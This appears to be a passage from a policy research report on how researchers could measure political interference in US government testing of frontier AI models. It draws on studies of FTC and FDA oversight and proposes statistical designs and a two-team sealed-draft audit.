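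Hearings can still bring out facts quickly when a witness cooperates, as the head of the export-control bureau did in July when a House committee asked about the order against Anthropic. Export-control information is mostly confidential, but the 2018 export law requires officials to give it to a relevant committee if the chairman or the senior minority member asks. The senior minority member could therefore request the risk evaluation behind the June order without the majority's support.

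Congress also controls the centre's small budget, but cutting it would hurt the testers more than the people who silenced them. Congress could put more pressure on the White House by withholding money from Cairncross's office until publication resumed, or by giving the centre extra money only for published tests. Either would normally need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

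### Inspectors general

The Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate the halt without waiting for Congress. Inspectors general can examine their department's records, interview its staff and report their findings to Congress. They can recommend that an agency publish its work but cannot order it to.

The Executive Office of the President, which includes Cairncross's office, has no inspector general. An investigator at Commerce could find out what CAISI's staff were told, but might not be able to establish who in the White House made the decision or why. The investigator is likely to uncover less the more CAISI's senior staff answer to the White House.

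Inspectors general are also easy to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

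## How can political influence on decisions be measured?

If an agency never clashes with its political leaders, its staff may be acting independently and happen to agree with them, or they may be working out what the leaders want and doing it before anyone asks. Researchers call these two explanations observationally equivalent because both predict the same visible decisions. The table gives four invented examples.

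| Model | Leader wants | Agency decides | Staff's own view, if independent | Staff's own view, if obedient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Release | Release | Delay |
| B | Delay | Delay | Delay | Release |
| C | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| D | Delay | Delay | Delay | Release |

Outsiders can see what the leader wants and what the agency decides, but not what the staff privately think. The independent staff follow their own judgement on all four decisions, while the obedient staff do so only on model C and defer to the leader on the other three.

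Counting public disputes doesn't reliably measure political influence. In the 1970s many people thought Congress had lost control of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, partly because it held few hearings about the agency. Weingast and Moran replied in a 1982 magazine article, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, that Congress would also hold few hearings if it controlled the agency well. Officials who know that a committee can cut their budget or embarrass them at a hearing will usually try to avoid angering it, so the committee rarely has to do either.

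They looked instead at what the FTC did as the membership of the Senate subcommittee overseeing it changed. They measured the senators' views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group. These ratings predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. In the years between 1964 and 1976 when the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses.

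An open clash between an agency and its overseers can also be misleading. The FTC looked rebellious when senators attacked it in 1979 for overreaching, but it may simply have been slow to adjust to new members on the subcommittee that oversaw it. Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before, and the members' average rating fell from 57 to 26 over the next two years. The FTC was still working on cases that the previous members had encouraged.

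The full study, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983), was controversial. *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (Muris, 1986) disputed how much control Congress had, and Weingast and Moran published a reply. In 1987, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that showing how Congress could control an agency does not prove that it did, and that the FTC research paid too little attention to presidents and the FTC's own chairmen. Public enthusiasm for consumer protection might also have influenced the senators and the FTC separately.

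A good test therefore needs something that changes what leaders want without changing the facts that staff have to judge.

### Breaks after a change of leadership

One way is to look for a sudden change in an agency's output when someone new takes charge. A simple model is

output = a + b × month + c × new leader

where "new leader" is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The number b is the existing trend, and c is the jump that the trend does not explain. Suppose an agency brought 50 cases in January and one more each month after that. It should bring 62 the following January. If a new head takes over at New Year and the agency brings only 45, the estimate of c for that month is −17. Researchers also have to allow for the fact that one busy month often follows another, or they may mistake ordinary drift for a break.

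Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied how the output of seven American agencies changed over time under Presidents Carter and Reagan. All seven responded to political tools. Appointments mattered most, ahead of budgets, new laws, signals from Congress and reorganisations.

A new agency head often arrives at the same time as other changes. A recession began in July 1981, six months after Reagan took office, and could have affected how many violations occurred. Studying several agencies helps separate the two influences, because a recession hits them all at once while their new heads arrive on different dates.

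This method would not yet work for the US AI testing centre, now called CAISSI. The centre had three heads, including the acting director, between April and July 2026, and it publishes too few assessments to establish a trend.

### Time to decision

Officials can also influence policy by waiting. Political pressure may change only the date of a decision, so researchers measure how long decisions take. They often use the hazard rate, which is the chance that a decision happens in a given period if it has not happened already:

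hazard rate = decisions made in the period ÷ cases still undecided when it began

If an agency has 100 applications and approves 20 in the first month and 20 in the second, the hazard rate (the share of pending applications approved that month) rises from 20% to 25%, because only 80 were still pending when the second month began. Researchers who use hazard rates can include cases still undecided when the study ends, which they would have to leave out of an average waiting time.

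Daniel Carpenter applied this approach to the FDA in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002). In his model, the FDA learns more about a drug by waiting, but patients and journalists become more impatient. The FDA approves the drug when learning more is no longer worth the political trouble of waiting. He found that drug review times were shorter when the disease the drug treated got more press coverage and when the richest group representing its patients had more money.

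That is evidence of political influence in a broad sense, but not of orders from a president. Reviews can also speed up for more ordinary reasons. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) examined 766 drugs and found that large companies got faster approvals mainly because the FDA knew them better and because it favoured early treatments for a disease. If OpenAI's models pass government tests faster than a small company's, the reason may be that testers have more experience with OpenAI.

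Researchers can also mistake an earlier trend for the effect of political influence. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA accepted review deadlines in return. Approvals became faster, but *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* finds that they had been getting faster before the law. Simply comparing approval times before and after 1992 would therefore overstate the law's effect.

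*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that drug approvals piled up just before the FDA's review deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more safety problems, such as severe warnings or withdrawals from the market. The researchers suspect that staff had too little time to work out warnings and discuss how doctors should use the drugs. The study could not assign deadlines at random, and FDA officials had disputed an earlier article on the same subject.

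Researchers could look for the same pattern in the 30 days of early access that the June 2026 executive order allows the government. If testers finished most reviews on days 28 to 30 and later found more mistakes in those reviews, the time limit would probably be too short. Researchers could conclude this without proving that anyone had made an improper call.

### Turnover and performance

If officials leave or do worse work when they disagree with their leaders, personnel and performance records should show it. To test this, researchers first need to measure how far officials' political views are from those of their leaders. Clinton et al. (2012) developed a way to place individual officials and agencies on the same political scale as presidents and members of Congress. They did this partly by asking federal executives how they would have voted on questions that Congress had decided.

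*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) used career records of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to compare departures before and after presidential elections in agencies with different political leanings. Senior career officials left more often after a new president took office, particularly from agencies whose political leanings differed from his.

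Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found no comparable political cycle in departures across the whole civil service. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other study, since a few thousand senior officials have little effect on the workforce average.

Researchers also measured the performance of officials who manage government contracts. When the presidency changes party, the same official can go from agreeing with the president to disagreeing with him, so the researchers could compare the official's work before and after. Contracts had larger cost overruns when the official and the president were on different sides. The researchers think officials were probably less motivated when they disagreed with the president.

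Comparing each official's work only with their own other work controls for differences in ability between officials, but the method needs many similar tasks and a measure of quality, such as cost overruns. AI testers do few similar tasks, and it may be years before anyone knows whether an assessment was right. Party registration would also be a poor measure of disagreement about AI risk.

Appointees also leave evidence in public documents when they formally hand their powers to civil servants. Feinstein and Nou, in *Strategic Subdelegation*, found that appointees do this more when their politics are close to those of the civil servants, and especially in the last months before another party takes over. For AI, researchers could record whether the Commerce Secretary gives a career official power over export orders or test reports, and whether he later takes it back.

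### Ratings of independence

Researchers can also measure how well the law protects an agency from political control. In *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015), Jennifer Selin coded 50 features of 321 US federal agencies, such as whether a president can freely dismiss the head and whether the White House reviews the agency's rules. Using a statistical model of which features occur together, she scored each agency on two underlying qualities, the limits on who can lead it and the limits on political review of its policies.

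The second score matters because some agencies with ordinary appointees are protected in other ways, such as by raising their own money. CAISI has hardly any legal protection of either kind, so it would probably score near the bottom on both.

However, a law only determines how hard it should be to influence an agency, not how much anyone has influenced it. The FDA had the same legal position when it gave way to pressure over hydroxychloroquine as when it resisted pressure over vaccine trials, helped by its reputation and allies. Researchers can ask experts to rate an agency's actual independence, but the experts may rely on the same news reports as everyone else. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control* argues that researchers need far more data, including on officials' expertise, political preferences and support from outside groups, to explain why political control varies.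 That study had data on over 1,000 public organisations, whereas there are only a few AI testing bodies in the world.

### Drafts, leaks and interviews

Comparing a draft with the published version gives more direct evidence of interference. In 2005 the New York Times published edits that Philip Cooney, a White House official who had worked for the oil industry, had made to government climate reports. A House committee later found that Cooney and his colleagues had exaggerated scientific uncertainty or played down human influence on the climate in at least 294 edits to a single research plan.

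Two people could separately label each edit to an AI test report as a correction, a clarification or a change in the stated risk, without knowing who made the edit or whether officials had pressed for it. If they often disagreed, the labels would be too subjective to use. Editors also soften claims for good scientific reasons, so researchers would need to compare these edits with those in drafts of reports that nobody tried to influence.

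A 1993 executive order set a partial precedent when it required agencies to identify for the public what had changed in major regulations during White House review. But comparing drafts can't reveal a finding that a tester left out of the first draft because he expected trouble.

Leaks and interviews can help explain why someone changed a document, but they come from people who want to talk. *Tales From the Swamp*, James Sherk's collection of accounts from former Trump appointees, published by the America First Policy Institute, alleges that Labor Department staff deliberately delayed a regulation. It reports that about a dozen staff asked for a year to draft a text that a competent private lawyer could have written in two or three weeks. The staff might reply that they also needed time for legal research and economic analysis. The department's files could help settle this, because they should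 show how long similar staff took to draft similar rules when they had no political objection.

An interviewer can reduce some of the bias by asking everyone in a unit the same questions, including people who saw no interference, and by checking the answers against emails and dates. A list experiment would not help much because an AI testing unit has too few staff.

### What could be measured for frontier AI?

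Researchers need to know what testers found, when they found it, and whether officials stepped in before or after. The table shows how much of this was public in late 2026.

| Record needed | What it would help researchers learn | Was it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Date the company submitted the model | How long the government had it | Rarely |
| Dates tests began and ended | How long testers needed | Sometimes |
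| Date officials cleared the model | Whether it waited after testers had finished | Only through press sources |
| Dates of limited and general release | How long customers waited | Yes |
| Log of contacts with officials | Who asked for what, and when | No |
| Drafts and comments on them | What changed, and at whose request | No |
| Testing rules | Whether a delay followed normal procedure | No; the White House had not published its framework |

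Even partial dates can be useful. CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 nine days after it finished the tests. If nine days were typical, a two-month gap would be a reason to ask questions. For GPT-5.6, the public knows the dates of the limited and general releases but not when testers finished, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers or their political superiors caused the wait.

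The biggest gap is in public records of contact between companies and officials. American companies must file quarterly reports that list the agencies they lobbied, but not the date of each call or the name of each official. Anyone can request records from the Commerce Department under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can usually withhold internal drafts. Many White House records will stay closed to such requests until at least 2034, five years after the president's term ends.

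### The decision register

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a decision register in October 2026 that would fill some of these gaps. A company would record each important decision before acting on it, including earlier choices that shape a release, such as which tests to run. The record would cover five things:

- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said
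- who made the decision
- whether anyone could still stop and reverse it
- what happened afterwards

The public would see a summary of each decision, including who made it, whether anyone had challenged it and how it turned out. An independent supervisor would see everything else, including the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without colleagues or politicians finding out from the summary. If the company withheld something from the summary, it would have to say why and for how long. Government bodies that use frontier models would keep a register too. They could classify a record's contents but not its existence.

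Each company would also publish how long it took to build a new model and how long an independent team took to complete a review with a scope fixed in advance. A review that got much shorter after a call from the White House would deserve attention, although better testing tools could also explain it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to keep the raw logs because they expect companies to try to manipulate these figures, for example by starting the clock late.

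Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea. They designed the register to establish who is responsible for a decision, and it has no separate entry for contacts with politicians. An official who calls a chief executive neither supplies evidence nor makes the decision, so the official's name might never appear. To measure political influence, a register would need an entry for every contact from an elected leader or appointee about the model, with the date and the request. It would also have to cover a testing agency's decision to publish or withhold a report. The current proposal for governments focuses on programmes that use AI, so it might not include the halt at CAISI.

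### How much can a few releases show?

Better records would not increase the number of cases. Suppose researchers know how many days passed between the end of testing and general release for six comparable models. Officials pressed the companies over three of the models, which were released after 20, 15 and 13 days. The other three were released after 9, 6 and 2 days, so pressure appears to have caused delay.

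A permutation test asks how easily this could happen by chance. If pressure had no effect and officials were equally likely to press over any three of the six, the number of possible groups would be

6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

There are 20 ways to choose three models from six, and only one of those groups contains the three longest waits. If pressure had no effect, the chance that the three pressed models would have the longest waits would be 1 in 20, or 5%. No result from three pressed and three unpressed models can be stronger. With four of each, there are 70 possible groups, so the strongest possible result would have a 1 in 70 chance, or about 1.4%.

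These figures assume that researchers decided in advance to look only for delay. Political pressure on AI companies can also speed up a release, and a test that allows for either effect doubles the chances to 1 in 10 and 1 in 35. In the delay-only test with six models, the chance would also have doubled, to 2 in 20, if the unpressed model that waited 9 days had waited 14.

Researchers who test several measures are more likely to mistake chance for political influence. If they tested release dates, edits and staff departures separately, each with a 1-in-20 chance of a false positive, and the three were unrelated, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 14%. They should therefore choose their main measure before seeing the data. They should also avoid counting related cases as independent. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are closer to one case than two, because a single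 order took both offline.

### Why pressure on risky models distorts the comparison

The permutation test assumes that officials were equally likely to apply pressure over any of the models. In practice, they would probably choose the models that worry them most, and those may take longer to test and fix even without pressure.

Suppose that without political pressure, an ordinary model waits 10 days for release and a risky one waits 20. Officials pressure companies to speed up only the risky releases, which cuts those waits to 15 days. A researcher who compares the two groups finds waits of 15 days with pressure and 10 without, and concludes that pressure added five days when it removed five. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

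A researcher could limit the comparison to models with the same level of risk, but political pressure might have influenced the official risk ratings. The researcher would need ratings made before the officials got involved, or by people the officials couldn't influence. Even then, if officials applied pressure over every risky model, there would be no risky models without pressure to compare them with.

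### A design that could work

Researchers could avoid much of this problem by having two teams test the same model. One team would work for the government agency under study, and the other would work at a university or answer to different leaders, as staff at the UK AI Security Institute do. Both would agree on the tests in advance and write their reports before any political official saw the results.

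Each team would then seal its draft, perhaps by publishing a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone altered the file, recomputing the hash would almost certainly give a different code. The hash would not reveal the findings, so even a team writing a secret report could publish one. The agency would also log contacts with political officials. An auditor with the right clearances, perhaps at the Government Accountability Office, would later compare the sealed drafts with the final reports.

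Suppose the agency's draft report gives a model a 40% success rate at a set of cyberattacks, but the final report gives 25%. The outside team's figure falls only from 38% to 37%. The agency's figure falls 14 points more than the outside team's, and the model's riskiness can't explain the difference because both teams tested the same model. The auditor would still need to ask the agency for its reasons, since the agency might have found a real mistake.

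This would also yield more evidence from a few cases. If the agency's figures were equally likely to move up or down relative to the outside team's when nobody interfered, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance of them moving down for all five models. Each report would also contain many findings, although 30 edits by one official are not 30 independent cases.

The design would miss some of the most important kinds of influence. An official could make a call on a private phone and leave the call out of the log. He could also decide which models or dangers the agency tests. Both teams might face pressure, or the second team might not get the model, as could have happened after the White House's request about British testers.

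It would also miss staff who soften a finding before they seal the draft. The outside team might notice that the agency's results were consistently milder, but honest differences in skill could have the same effect. Researchers could learn more by asking the agency to repeat an old test after a change of government. The files of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 do not change once downloaded. If the agency ran the same test on the same files in 2029 and reached a very different conclusion, a change in the model could not explain it, though a change in staff might. This would not work for most leading American models, because their developers keep the files and can withdraw the models.
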